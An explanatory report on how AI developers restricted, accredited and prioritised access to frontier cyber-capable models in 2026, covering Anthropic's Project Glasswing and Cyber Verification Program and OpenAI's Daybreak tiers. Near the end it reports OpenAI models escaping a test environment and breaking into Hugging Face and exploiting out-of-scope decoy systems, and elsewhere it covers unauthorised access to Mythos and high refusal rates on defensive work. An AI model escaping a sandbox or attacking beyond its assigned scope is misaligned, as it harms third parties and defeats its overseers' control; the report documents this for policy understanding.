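# Accredited, Restricted and Government-Priority Access to Frontier AI

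## What restricted, accredited and government-priority access are

Companies that build artificial-intelligence models mostly sell access to them over the internet. A customer opens an account, gives payment details, accepts the terms of use and starts sending requests, either through a chat page or through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's own software send them. The company asks little about who the customer is or what the work is for. This is *open commercial access*, and it remains the normal arrangement for most models. In 2026, however, American developers began to hold back some of their *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They offered these models first, or only, to organisations they had invited, people who had passed a check, or governments.

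Developers also limit open commercial access with *safeguards*: refusals, filters that block certain requests, and monitoring of what users do. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Finding software flaws is a *dual-use capability*, meaning that it is useful for both protection and attack. An engineer who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may begin with the same request, so a filter strict enough to stop the criminal also stops the engineer. A special access channel lets the developer assess the user as well as the request.

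### Three kinds of channel, five questions

An *access channel* is a standing arrangement that settles who may use a model, which version of it, when and on what terms.

Under *restricted access*, a developer or a government picks the users by invitation or by order, and other organisations have no open way to apply. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) began this way in April, when the company gave organisations that secure critical software access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. *Accredited access* is open to any applicant who passes a stated check of identity, profession or purpose. Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI now runs under the name Daybreak, offers this kind of access to security professionals.

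*Government-priority access* lets a government use a model before others, use a less restricted version, or go first when capacity is short. US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, for instance, asks developers to give the federal government a voluntary preview of up to 30 days, before any "trusted partner" gets access, if a model's cyber capability passes a classified threshold. A *trusted partner* is an organisation that may use a model before its general release. The label does not show whether the developer or the government chose the partner. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence and security institute RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel objects that the phrase can work as a political designation rather than the technical level of access one would expect.

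Hurel also asks who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. A full description of a channel also includes what its users get and whether the developer sells a public version at the same time.

| | Open commercial access | Restricted access | Accredited access | Government-priority access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the users? | Nobody, beyond payment and terms | The developer, a government, or both | Usually the developer | The government, or the developer by agreement with it |
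| By what criteria? | Payment and acceptance of terms | The selector's judgement, often unpublished | Published proofs of identity, profession or purpose | Public office or a public mission |
| What do users get? | The public version with its full safeguards | Earlier use, fewer safeguards, or both | Mainly fewer safeguards | Earlier use, a less limited version, or guaranteed capacity |
| What can a refused applicant do? | Buy from another developer | Wait for an invitation | Apply again with better evidence | Wait for general release |
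| Is a public version on sale too? | It is the public version | Sometimes, in a weaker form | Usually | Not during a preview; usually afterwards |

Channels that publish their criteria also tend to offer recourse, because applicants who know the criteria can tell what was missing. Applicants rejected from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, its channel for security professionals, may reapply after seven days and keep access to the public models in the meantime. However, they must reapply to the same company, which may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An organisation that was never invited to a restricted channel has less recourse, since there may be no decision to contest.

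A channel can give its users a capability before others get an equivalent one. The time between the two is the users' *head start*, which may last days or many months.

Access tiers can also differ in their safeguards. Anthropic's programme has three tiers: Defense Access for protective work, Red Team Access for authorised attacks on systems to test them, and Specialized Access for testing systems such as power grids. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the company ran its Claude Opus 5.5 model on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a multistage cyber operation. The model made five attempts at each challenge under each type of access tested, and only the safeguards differed. For an ordinary account, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense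 Access they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34. These are Anthropic's own figures, and because the test consists of attacks, they give little idea of how often Defense Access interferes with ordinary defensive work.

Guaranteed capacity matters when more people want to use a service than it can carry at once. US telephone networks offer it through the *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS)*, run by the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A subscriber enters a personal number, and the call gets priority on the congested public network without cutting off calls in progress or denying other callers use of the lines. The call may still queue for up to 30 seconds. CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2024)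 says that financial firms, energy companies and non-governmental organisations with essential missions can subscribe, as well as government offices.

By contrast, the US military once had a better version of the Global Positioning System (GPS) than civilians did. From 25 March 1990, the Defense Department deliberately added error to the satellite signals, which limited the specified civilian accuracy to 100 metres, while military receivers with the right encryption keys removed the error (National Research Council, *The Global Positioning System*, 1995). President Clinton ended the practice in 2000, saying that civilian users would benefit, that the impact on national security would be minimal according to threat assessments, and that the military could now deny the signal region by region (*Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, 2000).

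### Three applicants

Suppose a bank's security team, an independent security researcher and a defence agency all want a frontier model to help them find flaws in software. Each can buy the public version. Anthropic says they can use it to review code, patch known issues and sort security alerts. Its safeguards may block them when they try to prove that a flaw is exploitable, or to break into a system they have permission to test.

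The bank cannot apply to a restricted channel. The developer invites it only if it considers the bank's software important enough. The bank can apply to an accredited channel. For Defense Access, it supplies its legal name, address and registration number, describes its security work, and attests that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys, the credentials its software uses, at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

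If the bank also wants to stage attacks on its own systems, it needs Red Team Access, which requires much more documentation. It must show that it runs a serious security programme, for example with a current certificate for ISO/IEC 27001 (an international standard for information security) or a bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws, that has run for at least 12 months. It must also name the team's leader, give the team's approximate size, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide staff certifications, public evidence of the team's work or a redacted test report. Finally, it must attest to background checks and to control over the devices its testers use. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but warns that demand has slowed reviews.

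If the bank's team wants to test interbank transfer infrastructure, it needs Specialized Access, for which Anthropic reviews every applicant with the US government and sets no target date. The bank must show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it cannot do under Red Team Access. Operating critical infrastructure is not enough by itself to qualify. Under government-priority access, the bank waits unless a government extends its own priority to essential private firms, as the telephone scheme does.

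Individual researchers have fewer ways to get access than organisations do. Project Glasswing took organisations. Defense Access does accept individuals, including volunteers who maintain open-source software and people who earn rewards for reporting flaws. An individual applicant shows government-issued photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and gets access for one person. Red Team Access and Specialized Access are open only to organisations, so a professional tester would have to join or start a firm. A small firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two certified testers, and evidence of recent client work. Even after admission to a tier, users need separate approval to work for clients, because the basic grant covers only independent research and the user's own code and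 systems. Under a government preview, individual researchers get access last, along with the rest of the public.

The defence agency shows that a user's identity does not determine the kind of channel. A developer may invite the agency to a restricted channel, as it would a company. The agency may also apply for Red Team Access, where Anthropic lists government red teams separately and asks them for much the same proof as a company's team, except evidence of a security programme. Neither route gives the agency priority. It has government-priority access only if it gets the model before others, gets a version that others cannot have, or goes ahead of them in the queue. A bank that fails a check can try again or go elsewhere, whereas a government that is refused access can order the developer to provide it. RUSI's commentary says of the American preview that a government can also command what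 developers offer voluntarily.

Actual channels mix these kinds of access. Specialized Access takes applications, which makes it accredited, but CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes a small group of organisations that Anthropic vets together with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing pass into it without new approval for the models they already use, so some users came by invitation and others will come by application. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Cyber model first to select customers inside Daybreak Red, a tier for approved security professionals. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the tier's remaining customers were to follow over the coming weeks, so until then a restricted channel ran inside an accredited one. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product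 to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in June 2026 to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, which gave the government a say in who could use a company's product. In such cases, the five answers are a better guide to a channel than its name.

### Why a developer can control access at all

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers or a cloud provider's. The customer sends a request and gets an answer but never receives the file. Shevlane, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, compares this arrangement in the essay *Structured Access* (2022) to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The visitor can use those rooms without owning the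 building or having its plans.

Because every request passes through the developer's interface, the developer can require a login, assign the account a tier, filter inputs and outputs, limit the number of requests, keep records and close the account. Anthropic's programme uses most of these controls. Members must let the company retain their data so that it can look for misuse, unless they have an exemption. An organisation may give Red Team Access to at most 75 people and Specialized Access to at most 25. If it exceeds a limit on Anthropic's own developer platform, all its workspaces there lose that access until it is back within the limit. When the model runs on a cloud provider's platform, the developer needs that provider's help. On one of Google's platforms, for example, the customer has to switch on data sharing with Anthropic for each model. A developer can also withdraw a model from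 everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026, when it cut off all customers' access to two models within days of releasing them, after a government order about foreign users.

These access controls do not work for an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Users can retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot see their requests or recall the copies. Shevlane considers partial measures and finds them weak. A developer could send the file only to chosen people, but they can pass it on. The developer could also require an expiring licence key, but software is harder to protect on someone else's machine, and the developer still cannot monitor its use.

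Publishing most of a model and holding back a part doesn't help either. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by releasing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and had the full chatbot. Shevlane argues that instructions and software have no "sweet spot" at which a person knows enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. The developer therefore has to control how the model is used, which requires keeping the model file private.

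A developer can lose control of a hosted model if its weights leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A competitor can also copy a model without stealing the file, by collecting its answers in bulk and training a new model on them, which is called distillation. Shevlane suggested quotas on requests as one defence. OpenAI said at the launch of GPT-6 Cyber that it was seeing more groups try to distil its models, according to The Indian Express. Hosting gives a developer control over only its own copy of a capability, and its head start lasts only until someone else steals, copies or independently builds an equivalent.

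### From staged release to structured access

Developers had held models back before. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in e-mail or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI called a staged release: the version with 355 million parameters came out in May, the one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. The company wanted time to study each size before releasing the next, and to give the public time to grow more sceptical of what they read.

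While the larger versions stayed private, OpenAI shared them with four research partners. Cornell University studied how easily people fall for machine-written disinformation, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied use by terrorists and extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect generated text. Partners signed a non-commercial legal agreement to receive the model, used a secure interface to sample from it, or did both. This was restricted access as defined above, and OpenAI chose who received it. Its purpose was narrower than that of the 2026 channels because the partners were given access to study the model and had no licence to use it commercially.

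The episode was also an early indication of how long a head start lasts. Before the nine months were over, students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University had independently replicated GPT-2, and the Brown group had published its version. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer work as a release strategy, since motivated people could reproduce the results anyway. They had found minimal evidence of misuse but admitted that their monitoring of public forums could easily miss states and skilled criminal groups.

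Shevlane defines *structured access* as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which the developer builds by technical and often bureaucratic means. It aims to prevent the user from doing harm with the system and from getting round the limits by modifying or reproducing it. He does not count GPT-2's release as structured access because it achieved neither aim. The smaller versions were worse at everything, useful or harmful, so restricting size was a crude way to limit misuse, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it. He calls this kind of release *selective disclosure*, in which some information is released and the rest is withheld.

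OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, fits Shevlane's definition better. The company kept it on a server, approved the users, and sorted uses into those that were generally safe (pulling keywords out of a passage), those that were forbidden (spam), and those it judged case by case (social media posts). Shevlane distinguishes limits built into the software from what he calls procedural controls, the rules about who may use a system and for what. He notes that a developer could offer different tiers of access to different types of user. The accredited channels of 2026 apply that idea to cybersecurity.

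He also raised the objection that such a system gives power to developers, who have a commercial interest in the outcome and may not be accountable for their choices. He replied that governments or independent bodies could instead set the standards for who gets which capability. A year earlier, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had proposed something more specific, a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly because auditors who depend on a developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

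Someone would have to build the institutions that both replies describe, while a developer that already controls its servers can start choosing users without them. RUSI's 2026 commentary still found access standards fragmented, with developers setting them ad hoc for different groups and governments trying to reclaim some control.

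## Project Glasswing: access by a developer's invitation

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to sell it to the public. Only organisations Anthropic chose would get access, through Project Glasswing, for defensive security work. Fortune (2026) had already reported on the model in March, after Anthropic accidentally made a draft blog post public. In the draft, Anthropic rated the model far ahead of any other in cyber capability and predicted a wave of models that would exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Shares in several security companies fell 5% to 11% after the report.

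### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic said that within a few weeks it had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. It found them in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, 16 years old, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video. According to Anthropic, the model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

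Mythos Preview was also much better at turning flaws into working attacks than Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's next-best model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's results from a test on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic reran the test with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

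Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same capability soon, and in June it estimated that this would take 6 to 12 months. Some of them might release such a model without protections. Until then, the owners of important software had a chance to find and fix its flaws before attackers could easily find them. Anthropic did not think it could sell the model with filters in the meantime, because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and knew of no other developer that had them. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first.

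Willison noted on launch day that a company gets free advertising by calling its product too dangerous to sell, but he still thought the caution was warranted. He looked up the correction that OpenBSD had published on 25 March and found that the surrounding code was indeed 27 years old, which confirms one flaw out of the thousands. He also quoted maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who said that AI-written bug reports had recently gone from mostly worthless to often good. They were talking about AI tools in general, so their comments support the alarm more than they support holding back this one model.

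### Partners, permitted uses and money

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced the project. Some of them sell security products or AI models, so early access also has commercial value for them.

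Partners could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic expected them to search code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the code, secure the computers and phones on their networks, and run penetration tests (authorised break-in attempts). Some found other uses. At one partner bank, according to Anthropic, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's e-mail account.

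Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for its own model and gave $4 million in cash. Of the cash, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security bodies, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. Once the credits ended, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (words or parts of words sent to the model) and $125 per million output tokens. In return, Anthropic asked partners to share lessons with one another as far as they could, and it promised a public report within 90 days.

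### How Anthropic chose the organisations

In April Anthropic gave only a general criterion, that the chosen organisations were responsible for software much of the world depends on. It was more specific on 2 June, when it extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The expansion added organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many of the new members were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* calls the new members invitees. Maintainers of open-source software were a small exception to the invitation rule, since they could ask for access through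 another Anthropic programme, Claude for Open Source.

Anthropic said that the 150 organisations were in more than 15 countries, but did not name the organisations or the countries. It also did not say how it had estimated the number of people at risk, or whether it had turned anyone down. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those with access.

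The new organisations also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model, but the June announcement did not list those requirements. The nearest published guide is the list for Specialized Access, the tier Anthropic moved Glasswing members into in October. That tier requires phishing-resistant logins, single sign-on, managed devices with malware protection, controls on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. The June requirements may have been different, because existing members kept their old terms for the models they already used.

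Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners, and the US government gained some say over later ones. In April Anthropic mentioned only continuing discussions with officials about the model. It said the June expansion followed weeks of close collaboration with the government and others, and by August it was adding organisations to Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government". Anthropic's announcements do not make clear whether officials could reject a candidate.

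After June, about 200 organisations had invitations. In its June announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. A company cannot pick that many users one by one. In April, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body with members from industry and government might eventually be best suited to host work on this scale.

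### Unauthorised use

Members of a group on the chat service Discord told Bloomberg that they had got round the restriction and gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day, 7 April (Tech Brew, 2026). Fortune (2026), summarising Bloomberg's reporting on 23 April, said that the group had used the model continuously since then and still had access, but had not used it for cyberattacks.

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence that its own systems were affected. For about two weeks, people Anthropic had never vetted were using a model that it considered too dangerous to sell. According to Tech Brew's headline, they had it before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Neither account describes a theft of the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

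### What the partners found

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May. It said that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical, the top two severity grades. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

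The figure of 10,000 is the sum of what partners reported. Anthropic attributes it to the partners alone in one passage and to itself and the partners together in another. Anthropic gave few details of individual flaws because describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, and by convention the finder waits 90 days before publishing. Partners worked with third parties to check their findings, but Anthropic published no results from those checks, so outsiders had little way to verify the total.

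Anthropic's own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects is better documented. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical, so the model was usually right that a flaw existed but often overstated its severity. If the same share held for all 6,202, nearly 3,900 would be confirmed as high or critical.

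In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic public-relations move. He objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic would not release details, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The complaint about details is fair for the partners' total but less fair for the open-source work. Anthropic could cite outside testers against his last claim. The UK government's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. But that test measured attacking, and a model could lead at attacks without leading by as much at finding flaws.

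In October Anthropic released much larger numbers. CNA reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own open-source scanning had found 5,500 more up to October. More than 33,000 of them were rated high or critical. The partner figures came from a survey that only 33 organisations answered, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. Scaling up from 33 organisations to all of the roughly 200 partners gives about that multiple, but only if the other partners found as much as those who answered. The partners with the most to report may have been the most willing to answer.

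### How much of it was patched

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Counting flaws of all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found 97 patches for 1,596 reports across 281 projects. Anthropic pointed out that the 90-day window had barely begun and that some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. It also conceded that checking, reporting and repairing flaws takes human work, that many maintainers are volunteers, and that some had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

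Companies can patch vulnerabilities faster when they repair their own code. Anthropic said that customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Claude Security, its scanning product, with Opus 4.7, a generally available model.

The most persistent outside check comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability-information company VulnCheck, who follows the ledger in which Anthropic records its open-source findings. Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixes in early September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, showed that by 2 November findings had risen from 26,153 to 37,966, but fixes only to 217.

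| Date | What the source counted | Flaws | Patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | High or critical flaws reported to open-source maintainers (Anthropic) | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| 22 May | Flaws of all severities reported to open-source maintainers (Cloud Security Alliance) | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Early September | Entries in the public ledger (Garrity) | 2,736 | 202 | 7% |
| 6 October | Verified flaws from the partner survey and Anthropic's scanning (Punto Informatico) | over 135,000 | over 9,300 | about 7% |
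| 2 November | Entries in the public ledger (VulnCheck) | 7,349 | 217 | 3% |

These rows count different things, so the column does not show a steady decline. The ledger's share fell mainly because Anthropic added thousands of entries in two months. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners found in their own code. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives 217 as the number of vulnerabilities the whole project got fixed, which is too low if the October figure of 9,300 patches is even roughly right. Garrity has traced 442 entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws, to the company. That is about twice the number of fixes in Anthropic's ledger.

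Garrity also has doubts because he finds Anthropic's figures hard to reconcile. By November the company had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419, while the share of checked findings that it called genuine rose to 94.2%. The duplicate count and the 94.2% may be compatible, since a duplicate can still be a real flaw that somebody else reported first. But that would mean other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

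On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, an opt-in service for open-source projects that leaves more of the checking to the maintainers. The curl project rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. One project is a small sample, and other AI tools had already examined its code unusually closely. Even so, a rejection rate above half is far from the 90% accuracy the six security firms found in May, when specialists reviewed the flaws the model rated most serious.

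All these counts measure repairs. Whether the repairs came before attackers found the same flaws is a separate question.

### One model under two names

Anthropic said in April that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class to everyone. In June it released two versions of its next model. OODA Loop's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* says that both share a base model, but Claude Fable 5 had conservative safeguards and went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 dropped some of the restrictions, including some in cybersecurity, and went to a small group of partners. Within days, the government order mentioned earlier interrupted access to both. Anthropic later put Fable 5 back on sale and, after the government approved, restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.

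Fable's safeguards include classifiers, programs that flag risky-looking requests. A less capable model answers flagged requests in place of the public one. In the current version, Opus 4.8 answers those about cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers those about biology. Most Claude applications switch models automatically, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains, but API customers must set this up themselves. Most Fable users therefore have the full model for nearly everything except the subjects Anthropic considers dangerous.

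In August Anthropic found another way to let more people benefit from Mythos. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from letting users instruct the model directly. A user who receives only a list of flaws or a suggested patch has much less chance to steer the model towards an attack. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, where customers on its Enterprise plan can have it scan code they own. A person must approve each patch before it goes in. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos into their products on the same principle, and set up a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software.

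Mythos 5.1 was at first open only to a small set of vetted organisations. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program, the accredited channel described in the previous section, and let other security professionals apply for access to the model. Until then the Cyber Verification Program had covered only the Opus and Sonnet models.

By that time the Mythos model was not necessarily the best one for security work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that on CyScenarioBench, the test of multistage attacks, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Anyone could buy Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, but customers needed accreditation to use this capability, so access was now controlled through the safeguards rather than the model itself.

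Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released with Fable 5.2 on 9 November, regained the lead with 76.3% on the same test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. These are again Anthropic's own measurements. The company said that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing and about 40% fewer biology requests, and that its safeguards were as robust as before.

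Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both versions at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April. Vetted users therefore pay no more for the version with fewer safeguards.

### Who may use Mythos in December 2026

Mythos no longer requires an invitation. Anthropic includes versions 5.1 and 5.2 in all three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program. An individual with Defense Access, the lowest tier, can use them on an ordinary paid plan, although the cheapest plan, Pro, requires extra usage credits. The biology safeguards stay on in every tier, and life science researchers have a separate verification programme.

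Enterprise customers can use Mythos through Claude Security without joining either programme. Customers of other security firms may use it through a service or product that Anthropic has approved. Everyone else can buy Fable.

Anthropic still turns some organisations away. In October it said its considerations include the nature of an applicant's work, whether Anthropic can verify the applicant's identity, the applicant's legal environment, and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or put them to other uses. The conditions for Defense Access become stricter on 15 December, when members must use phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys.

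Former Glasswing members now have Specialized Access. Anthropic said in October that it was working with the US government to make more organisations in the United States and abroad eligible for that tier.

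## Trusted Access for Cyber: access by verification

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a program open to applications from anyone, on 5 February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. It launched alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's scale of dangerous capabilities. The model's new safeguards included automated monitors that sent suspicious requests to an older, weaker model. OpenAI warned in *Cyber Safety* that the monitors could mistake legitimate work for an attack. Affected users could regain access to the full model by verifying their identity, though OpenAI hoped that very few would need to.

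### Why OpenAI checks users

OpenAI's main reason for granting access by verification is that security requests are dual-use. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have long hindered good-faith work. OpenAI also expected other developers to offer many cyber-capable models soon, some of them open-weight. On that view, refusing everyone would delay attackers only briefly and deprive defenders of time to prepare. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, calls this period a "defender's window".

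A week after Anthropic named its Glasswing partners, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also justified verification on the grounds that it was neither practical nor appropriate to choose centrally who gets to defend themselves. OpenAI wanted clear, objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and planned to automate the checks over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

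The argument depends on how much a developer can learn from an identity check. A passport shows who an applicant is, but a criminal can hold a genuine one. Verification does make misuse riskier, since a banned user cannot simply open another account under an invented name. OpenAI acknowledges on its application page that the checks will not prevent all misuse and presents them as an addition to its other safeguards. Its criteria are also less objective than the April post suggests. OpenAI now weighs each applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which requires judging the applicant's importance, as choosing whom to invite does.

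### From one programme to two tiers

When the programme launched in February, individuals could verify themselves and companies could request access for a whole team, but researchers who wanted more permissive models had to express interest in an invite-only scheme. In April OpenAI added tiers and said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members of the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse security work less often. OpenAI initially gave it only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

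GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it had trained the model mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test. On 10 August the company reorganised the programme as Daybreak, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds specialised security models, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

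OpenAI was stricter with its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners, whom OpenAI called "alpha testers", would get the model's most advanced cyber capabilities. By the end of November, every Daybreak Red organisation could use Astra with fewer refusals, although they may not have had all the capabilities the alpha testers had.

GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work, followed on 5 November and was at first available only to selected Daybreak Red customers. Like Astra, it has the "Critical" cyber rating, the highest on OpenAI's scale. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI added stricter identity and account-security requirements and more monitoring.

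Some of that monitoring covers the model itself, because checking users does not stop a model from attacking the wrong target on its own. During the summer, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a major online repository of AI code. OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope a user sets. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* gives results from a test with decoy systems outside the assigned task. Without explicit safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber exploited them in 0.07% of cases, GPT-5.6-Cyber in 5.51% and the general model GPT-5.6 Sol in 49.5%. These figures come from OpenAI's own safety report, and a model may behave differently on a real company's network.

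### What each tier unlocks

OpenAI's help page of 30 November listed the following tiers. "Reduced refusals" means the model answers more security requests, though some safeguards remain in every tier.

| Access | Who can get it | Models with reduced refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol |
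| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | The models above, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Daybreak Red with separate approval | Red organisations that OpenAI approves for this model | Also GPT-6 Cyber |

The one exception to the table is someone with Blue access inside a Red-approved organisation, who also gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models.

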